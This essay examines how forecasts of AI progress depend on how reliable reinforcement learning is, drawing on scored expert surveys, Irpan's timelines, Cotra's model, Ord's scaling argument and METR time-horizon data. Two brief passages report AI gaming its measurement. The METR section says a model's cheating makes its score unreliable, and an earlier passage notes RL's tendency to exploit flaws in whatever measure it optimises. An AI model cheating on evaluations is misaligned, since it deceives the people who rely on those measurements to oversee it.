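| Fold laundry as well as people | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | no | 2027 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% | no | 2032 |
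| Play a random computer game at novice level within ten minutes | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | no | 2032 |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | no | 2027 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | no | 2027 |
| Beat people in a 5 km race | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | no | 2032 |

Over all 32 milestones, the researchers scored 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Rethink Priorities estimates that the researchers expected about nine milestones to have happened, and it counted ten that had.

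That close match combines two errors in opposite directions. For the ten game and robot milestones, the scored probabilities add up to 3.4 expected successes, and one happened. For the other 22, mostly about language, images and mathematics, they also add up to 3.4, and nine happened. In 2016, researchers seem to have expected too much from games and robots and too little from language. DQN and Dota 2 suggest that experts underestimate RL, but those examples leave out missed robot milestones such as laundry.

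The Brier score, however, was better for the ten game and robot milestones (0.11) than for the rest (0.26). This isn't evidence of special insight into RL, because a forecaster who gave every game and robot milestone a 10% chance would have scored 0.09.

### Disputed verdicts

Several of these verdicts are debatable. The StarCraft milestone required a program that wins at least half its games against the best players while seeing only the screen. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, beat professionals, but it didn't work from the screen image and wasn't clearly better than the best player. Rethink Priorities first counted the milestone as met, then changed its mind. One reader objected that AlphaStar's designers had limited how fast it could act, so a program without that limit might well have been feasible.

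Researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would succeed at Angry Birds within six years, but nobody had done it by 2023. Rethink Priorities thinks the main reason is that no major laboratory had seriously tried. The survey asked what laboratories could do, but the forecasts can only be scored against what laboratories did and announced. Rethink Priorities guessed that if the top laboratories had tried, there was a 40–50% chance they would have achieved two of four unmet milestones (Angry Birds, laundry, the Go task and the 20-minute Atari task). The researchers may therefore have been partly right about what was feasible in games and robotics, while overestimating how much of it anyone would try to build.

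Neither dispute affects the Brier score, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Disputes over 10% forecasts can change it much more. Rethink Priorities also reversed its verdict on whether AI could explain a program's moves in a game, and that change alone raised the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21. The verdict on professional Atari players is debatable too, because Agent57 had already beaten the standard human scores. Counting that milestone as met would raise the score for games and robots from 0.11 to 0.19.

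The verdicts on the survey's milestones date from 2023, but the researchers gave nearly half of those milestones a 50% chance of being reached by 2026. Scoring the survey again now would test their central estimates much better.

### The 2022 repeat

The 2022 survey used the same questions and a similar group of researchers, but its results look much worse. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of winning the World Series of Poker by 2027, although the AI program Pluribus had met that milestone in 2019. Their date for writing simple sorting programs in Python was 2025, but AI had done this in 2021. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

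Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. Part of that imbalance was unavoidable because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no forecast could have been late yet. The respondents' mistakes about things that had already happened are harder to excuse, although some may have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past.

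His explanation is that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might say "six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. Over those six years, the median forecast moved three years later. For the nine game and robot milestones that AI hadn't met, the median shift was 5.5 years, so researchers thought these were almost as far away in 2022 as they had in 2016.

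Researchers sometimes change their forecasts a lot in response to new results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. They gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this change may reflect advances in language processing.

But many of the answers depend on how the question is worded. When the 2016 survey asked how long it would take until there was a 50% chance of an AI writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years. When another version asked how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

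### Experts with the same evidence

A survey median also doesn't show why experts disagree. In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, 25 experts in fields including machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and mathematics explained what they thought deep learning couldn't do. They all considered deep learning useful, and together they named 40 limitations. They disagreed about how serious these limitations were and whether existing methods could overcome them.

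The more optimistic experts noted that much progress had come from more data and compute, and thought planning and reasoning might emerge from further scaling. The more pessimistic ones thought important insights were still missing. They considered past successes a weak guide to future progress because researchers might already have solved the easier problems. Both groups could have cited the Dota 2 system, which was trained at large scale but with hand-designed rewards.

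Both groups knew about the same results but disagreed about how much evidence success on one task provides about the next, which is close to the question of how reliable RL is. Later evidence partly supports each side, because larger networks now help on many RL tasks, but mostly with new architectures and training methods.

The interviewer chose people to get a wide range of arguments, so the interviews can't show how common each view was. But they suggest that forecasters should be careful about averaging experts' predictions. If half of a panel expects scaling to be enough within ten years and the other half thinks it will take a discovery no one has made yet, the average matches neither group's view. Forecasters would learn more by asking each expert which result would change their mind.

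### Reasons to defer and reasons not to

The best evidence for deferring to researchers is that simple corrections made their 2016 forecasts worse. When Rethink Priorities moved every date 1.5 times further away, the score, where lower is better, rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Bringing every date closer by the same factor raised it to 0.29, and assigning the forecasts to milestones at random raised it to 0.31. An outsider who adjusted the dates in either direction, thinking researchers generally too excited or too cautious, would therefore have done worse than one who accepted them. The result of the random reassignment suggests that researchers also knew something about which tasks were easier.

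Specialists may also be good at recognising which questions they can answer. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences, and human experts and language models were both right only about 20% of the time. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20%. This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, but judging whether a question has a foreseeable answer may be easier than judging whether one's own answer is right. If the finding carries over to machine learning, forecasters should ask RL specialists how predictable a result is before asking them to predict it.

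The case against deferring to experts is strongest for distant and unprecedented events. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no visible difference between experts' predictions and non-experts'. They argue that this is to be expected, because such forecasters get almost no feedback. Deferring is even harder when experts disagree, since an outsider can't choose between two large groups of experts by trusting expertise.

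These poor results are not all equally strong evidence against RL specialists. The 45 pairs in Wen and colleagues' test were about language processing, and the 2022 survey covered machine-learning researchers in general, most of whom had probably never trained a robot or a game-playing program. A specialist's view about whether a familiar method will work on a similar task next month still seems useful, especially if the specialist has tracked how often their past predictions were right.

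The accuracy of longer forecasts depends largely on whether progress comes from what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind" or "insight". Grind is steady work and money, and people can often predict its results fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody has a good method for predicting when one will arrive. RL has involved both. Once researchers had suitable architectures, they could extrapolate the gains from larger value networks, but they could not have predicted from earlier experiments when someone would find those architectures.

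## How forecasts of AI progress have relied on RL's reliability

Forecasters can estimate how likely further progress is to need a new insight in RL, even if they can't predict what that insight will be. This estimate is explicit in some forecasts and implicit in others' assumptions about data, compute or the next few training runs.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2032 if RL is reliable and a 15% chance if it isn't. "Reliable" here means that results keep improving with more compute and more training tasks, without anyone having to invent a new method. If r is the probability that RL is reliable in this sense, then:

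chance of the milestone = 0.60 × r + 0.15 × (1 − r)

Raising r from 30% to 70% raises the chance from 28.5% to 46.5%, so two forecasters who disagree only about RL could end up 18 percentage points apart. For a milestone that hardly depends on RL, with conditional chances of 40% and 35%, the same disagreement would move the forecast by only 2 points. It therefore makes sense to check how far apart the two conditional chances are before arguing about RL.

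New evidence changes r by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if RL is reliable than if it isn't. Suppose r is 30%, which means odds of 3 to 7, and a laboratory publishes an impressive success. The forecaster thinks this was 90% likely if RL is reliable and 50% likely even if it isn't, because many groups try and few publish their failures. The odds rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which raises r to about 44%.

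Suppose an independent group instead chooses a broad set of tasks, fixes the settings and the pass mark in advance, and reports the result whether or not RL passes. If a pass is 80% likely when RL is reliable and 10% likely when it isn't, a pass multiplies the odds that RL is reliable by 8.

| Evidence | Belief that RL is reliable | Chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 28.5% |
| A published success | 44% | 34.6% |
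| A pass on the broad test | 77% | 49.8% |
| A fail on the broad test | 9% | 18.9% |

Three published successes would raise the belief to 71% if they were independent, but they seldom are, because developers tend to pick tasks with the same convenient features, such as a fast simulator and a clear score.

### One specialist's forecasts

Alex Irpan has published both his doubts about RL and his forecasts for AI, so we can check how much his doubts affected his forecasts. He wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) while he was a robotics researcher at Google Brain. When people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

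Irpan had expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but software bugs stretched the work to six. His test task was to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The learner receives three numbers as input, outputs one, and earns more reward the closer the pendulum is to vertical. After he fixed the bugs, three of ten runs still failed, even though the runs differed only in their random seeds. That result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. From a published graph for another method, VIME, he inferred that about a quarter of runs had failed on a version of HalfCheetah with rarer rewards.

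In practice, he couldn't tell why a run had failed. If supervised learning had done no better than chance in 30% of runs, he would have been confident that his code had a bug. With RL, the cause could be a bug, a poor hyperparameter or bad luck.

Irpan also complained that deep RL needs a lot of data. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across the Atari games matched a person's. He also noted that standard tree search, which can try out moves in the emulator before choosing one, easily beat DQN. He conceded that this comparison was unfair but pointed out that someone who just wants a working system doesn't care. The best examples he could find of deep RL in commercial use were two projects at Google.

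The essay also quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy from his time at OpenAI. Karpathy had needed about six weeks to write a policy-gradient program that worked half the time on a set of problems. He added that design ideas from image recognition, such as residual networks and batch normalisation, did not help in RL, because the bottleneck was how little feedback the learner received. His experience is consistent with the later studies of repeatability. His claim about design ideas now looks wrong, at least for value networks, since Nauman and colleagues got large critics to work with residual layers and layer normalisation.

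Irpan listed conditions that make RL more likely to succeed, including nearly unlimited experience, self-play and rewards that arrive soon after the action. One way forward he suggested was to use RL only to fine-tune a system that had first learned in some other way, as the original AlphaGo had. Developers of language models later did much the same. Irpan was more doubtful that better hardware would fix everything.

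The essay's author moved his forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier, although a reader of the essay might have expected him to think advanced AI was far off and getting further away. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
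| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, calls the exact years in his forecast a gut feeling and asks readers to look at his reasons instead. Unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, had improved far faster than he expected, while deep RL had improved only a little faster. He had also underestimated research tools. Ten separate 26% improvements multiply to a tenfold gain and can be easier to achieve than one tenfold breakthrough. Finally, he had come to think compute mattered more, raising his estimate of its share of progress towards AGI from half in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024.

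In January 2024, Irpan (2024) moved only the early part of the forecast. He reasoned that AGI would still take a long time if scaling stopped working, but probably not if it kept working. RL had little to do with the change. Colleagues who trained language models on human preferences told him that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data were good. Robotics researchers had drifted towards imitating demonstrations, which was easier and used compute better. He recalled that self-play had worked only in a narrow range of game-like settings and had otherwise "sputtered and died".

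So Irpan kept most of his reservations about RL but still brought his early dates forward by 17 years, because much of the progress had come from another method. In the worked example, this corresponds to a higher chance of reaching the milestone without reliable RL. A forecaster who assumed in 2018 that RL from scratch was the only way to reach AGI would have drawn the wrong conclusion about AGI from an essay that was mostly right about RL.

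Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site, also objected to the jump in Irpan's 2020 forecast, which gave AGI a 10% chance over the next 15 years and a further 40% over the ten after that. Spread evenly within each period, this means a chance of about 0.7% a year until 2035 and 5.7% a year afterwards, if AGI hasn't already arrived. The 2024 version is smoother, at roughly 2% a year until 2028, 2.6% until 2035 and 4% in the following decade. Another reader found 10% by 2035 surprisingly low for someone who credited compute with 65% of progress, given how much more compute he expected developers to buy.

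By the end of 2024, RL was central to the field again with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *Late o1 Thoughts*, Irpan (2024) described things as "trending towards actual RL" but gave no new dates. By then he had moved to an AI safety team, and his main concern was that RL is unusually good at finding flaws in whatever measure it optimises.

### The horizon assumption in a formal model

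Irpan's forecasts were informal, but in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that tried to calculate when developers could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050, as Cotra recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

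The report takes the human brain as a guide to how large the system must be, and then estimates how much training it would need. RL enters through the horizon, which in this model is how long the system has to act, on average, before the training signal shows whether a change to it helped. In simplified form:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

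The middle term is 1 if a system can learn from every second of experience, 3,600 if it has to finish an hour of work before it learns anything, and 144,000 if it has to finish a 40-hour week. If the compute that developers can afford grows fourfold a year, the hour-long horizon delays the system by about 5.9 years and the week-long one by about 8.6 years. An assumption about how well RL works with delayed rewards can therefore affect a forecast as much as an assumption about the price of chips.

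The digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues supports the proportional form of the assumption, at least where the learner can already find some reward. But with language models, the assumption applies to less of the training. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, so its horizon is very short, and RL on long tasks begins only after the model has learned most of what it knows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that RL takes 1% of the compute when each sample lasts a second. Lengthening those samples to an hour multiplies total compute by 0.99 + 0.01 × 3,600, or about 37. Growth in compute would take 2.6 years to cover that increase, compared with 5.9 years if the total rose 3,600-fold.

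This large reduction in the penalty depends on the pretrained model occasionally succeeding at hour-long tasks. If it never does, neither version of the calculation applies.

### Two readings of EfficientZero

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, argued about what a single RL result meant for AI progress. Christiano expects progress on valuable problems to be fairly steady, because many people work on them and make each improvement as it becomes possible. Yudkowsky thinks a large jump could come from a line of research that few people are pursuing.

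EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict the results of its moves and then searches through the predicted futures. MuZero trained these predictions on only a few signals, such as rewards and value estimates. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next state with the network's encoding of the next screen. That encoding contains hundreds of numbers, so EfficientZero learns more from each frame. Its mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best.

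In the transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to compare the methods by how much more experience the older one would have needed to do equally well, rather than by their scores. The writer Gwern guessed that it would have needed about four times as much. Yudkowsky thought a jump of that size, if real, falsified Christiano's view in the part of AI that most resembled a path to AGI.

Christiano replied that the benchmark was only about two years old and had been improving quickly. He guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of four times and two times. On those figures, three years of work had multiplied data efficiency by 32, or about 3.2 times a year, so the latest fourfold gain was close to the average. MuZero had also not been designed for such short training, and a small academic group held the earlier record. He thought combining that group's prediction method with MuZero's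 search was an obvious step that took a lot of programming. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard to do the same thing and failed.

Yudkowsky replied that this defence conceded too much. He argued that if large jumps can happen in areas where few people have been working, they can also happen on the path to AGI, should it run through such an area. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this point. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more investment than language models had in 2021, and said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be a crucial ingredient for RL in robotics.

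Christiano also argued that one jump like this couldn't count heavily against him unless Yudkowsky's view had made it much more likely, because he himself put the chance of such jumps at 10% or more. The same reasoning applies to most arguments from single RL results. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky's view gives a 20% chance of a jump on any benchmark in any year and Christiano's gives 10%. One jump doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Each case without a jump multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.9, so about six such cases cancel it out, but people seldom count these cases when they discuss the jumps.

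The RL methods that developers have since published for language models, such as GRPO, haven't used EfficientZero's technique, and they came from a field with many competitors. This mildly supports Christiano, but it doesn't settle the argument, which was about the last steps before transformative AI rather than Atari.

### The price of more RL

After o1, forecasters had to treat RL as important. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wave of predictions that AGI would arrive soon, made in late 2024 and early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. It says scepticism grew later in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

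Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made one of the more quantitative cases for longer timelines in *How well does RL scale?* (2025). He distinguishes two ways to use more compute on a reasoning model. Developers can train it for longer with RL, or users can let it think for longer about each question, which takes more of what researchers call inference compute. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

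He then asks what it would take to match one of the jumps between generations of GPT, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last:

1. A 100-fold increase in training compute is worth roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute.
2. RL needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference does.
3. A thousand is three factors of ten, so RL needs six, which is a factor of 1,000,000.

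Ord calls this "breathtakingly inefficient". His figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a measurement, and it depends heavily on the first step, which converts training into inference. In an experiment with the board game Hex that Irpan describes, ten times more training was equivalent to 15 times more computation during play. At that rate, 100 times more training is equivalent to 225 times more inference, and the RL requirement falls to 225², or about 50,000.

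He attributes the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 to RL starting from a very low base. If RL uses 0.01% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase RL compute 10,000-fold while only doubling the total. Another 10,000-fold increase would raise the total about 5,000-fold. If total compute grew fourfold a year, that would take more than six years.

Information theory also gives a reason to expect RL to need a lot of compute, which fits Karpathy's remark about scarce feedback. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries an average of 0.08 bits per answer, even when an answer is 10,000 tokens long. In pretraining, every token provides a signal. But some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a web page doesn't help it fix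 a program, while a reward for a working program depends directly on whether it can.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds Ord's framing useful but objects that there is little data on how RL scales. It also argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so today's need for more inference compute may not be a burden for long.

Ord's exchange rate also may not hold at the start of training. A small amount of RL could teach a model to make use of long reasoning, and then no amount of extra thinking by the untrained model would match it. His estimate assumes movement along curves for particular systems, but Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of such a curve by allowing longer answers or using a different model. Developers constantly change both answer length and models. Ord's argument is strongest against forecasts that assume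 RL compute can keep growing as it did in 2024 and 2025, but it is much weaker as an estimate of total progress because it leaves out any contribution from better methods and training tasks.

### Whether better training tasks will bring a jump

An RL *environment* for a language model is a training task together with the software it runs in and a checker that scores the result. Some people think developers have so far scaled RL with poor environments, and expect progress in capabilities to accelerate suddenly once developers get good ones.

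Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) disagrees, although it expects environments to matter a good deal. It argues that developers were already improving them in late 2024 and 2025, and that this work produced a substantial part of the progress in those years. A trend that looks smooth from outside is the sum of many advances, each of which seems enormous to the people working on it. The next improvement is therefore part of what keeps the trend going, so forecasters who add its effect to the trend count it twice.

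AI companies spend enough that their budgets for RL environments could plausibly support steady improvement. Redwood Research estimated OpenAI's 2025 spending at around $30 billion. A twentieth of that would be $1.5 billion, and even $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000 in compute, so it is reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task well.

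Redwood Research also answers the objection that AI systems will soon build environments for themselves. It expects AI systems to help people build mediocre environments first, so the effect should appear gradually. If the problem is instead that companies keep bungling their largest training runs, it estimates that fixing this would be equivalent to perhaps a fourfold increase in compute, or only about half a year of progress.

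Redwood Research acknowledges that the trend does not account for every advance, and counts perhaps two in the last twenty years that clearly broke it. If such breakthroughs arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 26%. At Redwood's alternative rates, the chance is 14% (one every 20 years) or 35% (one every seven). So it is sensible to assume by default that a new RL technique is already in the trend, but there is a considerable chance of an advance that breaks it.

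### Learning on the job

Another objection is that this kind of RL teaches the wrong sort of skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote in June 2025 that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his work, but they were mediocre and didn't improve with practice. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and improves over months, whereas a model doesn't retain corrections after the session ends. Patel doubted that RL would solve this, because nobody builds a training environment for every small part of an editor's job.

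He gave even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and even odds that by 2032 it will learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Two researchers at Anthropic had told him they expected reliable agents for work like doing taxes by the end of 2026.

Patel's reasons for the later date are mostly about RL. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. With eight attempts per task, as in the GRPO example, that is 16 hours of activity for at most eight bits of feedback. The attempts can run in parallel, but developers still have to pay for them. Developers also lack a large body of recorded computer use for pretraining, so the model may start with a low chance of success, in which case RL needs many attempts, according to the theory of coverage. He adds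 that it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, even though training on mathematics and code with checkable answers sounds simple.

In replies published below the essay, readers disputed how fundamental the problem is. One argued that people also learn at work by something like RL. They judge for themselves or hear from a colleague that something went well or badly, and they adjust. In this reader's view, current models can't judge their own work robustly and need far more examples than people do, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and both are improving. Another reader, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, accepted most of Patel's argument but gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then to speed up the remaining research.

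Neither reply shows that Patel's dates are wrong. The first turns his objection into a question about whether there is enough data, and the second into one about who will do the research. If learning from few examples needs a new idea, a trend in existing benchmarks won't show when that idea will arrive. The second reply assumes that automated researchers would find it quickly.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel poses a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon and are enthusiastic about scaling RL. Companies are paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn such things by themselves, this effort is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that pre-taught skills are useful mainly because they help researchers build the system that later learns by itself. In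 that case, both the spending and the short timeline would make sense. But this would still depend on RL, because skills taught in artificial environments would have to carry over to research.

### Measured progress and RL's share of it

Some of these forecasts can already be compared with results. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Starting from that release, the predicted rate implies that the best models should have reached about 8.5 hours by March 2026 and 13 hours by June.

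METR's May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more, about twice what Redwood Research predicted. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours, close to the prediction, but the model's cheating makes that figure unreliable. A correction in March 2026 also lowered some of the January values by up to 20%. Progress has therefore been at least roughly as fast as Redwood Research predicted, and probably faster. There is no sign of the slowdown that Ord's argument alone might have led one to expect, although he was writing about the returns to compute, not time horizons.

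Patel's bets aren't due yet, and software tasks with clear tests are a poor proxy for them. The same is true of broader forecasts. For example, in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, though it considers the heads of the AI companies too optimistic.

RL's share of this progress is harder to estimate. Redwood Research thinks scaling up RL and reasoning models probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the earlier trend, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Over the same period, developers also changed their base models, gave them more time to reason and improved the software that lets them use tools. The rise in time horizons reflects the combined effects of RL and these other changes.

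Even a complete set of experiments wouldn't give a single figure for RL's share of the improvement. Ord's main claim is that RL helps mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning, so the effect of each depends on the other. The invented success rates below show how this affects the share credited to each.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 25% |
| After RL | 30% | 60% |

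Together, RL and longer reasoning add 40 points. Adding RL first raises the rate from 20% to 30%, a quarter of the gain, while adding it last raises the rate from 25% to 60%, seven-eighths of the gain. Both ways of calculating RL's share are correct. A forecaster who expects RL to stall should not subtract either share from the trend, because the value of longer reasoning would change as well. In this example, longer reasoning adds only 5 points without RL but 30 points with it.
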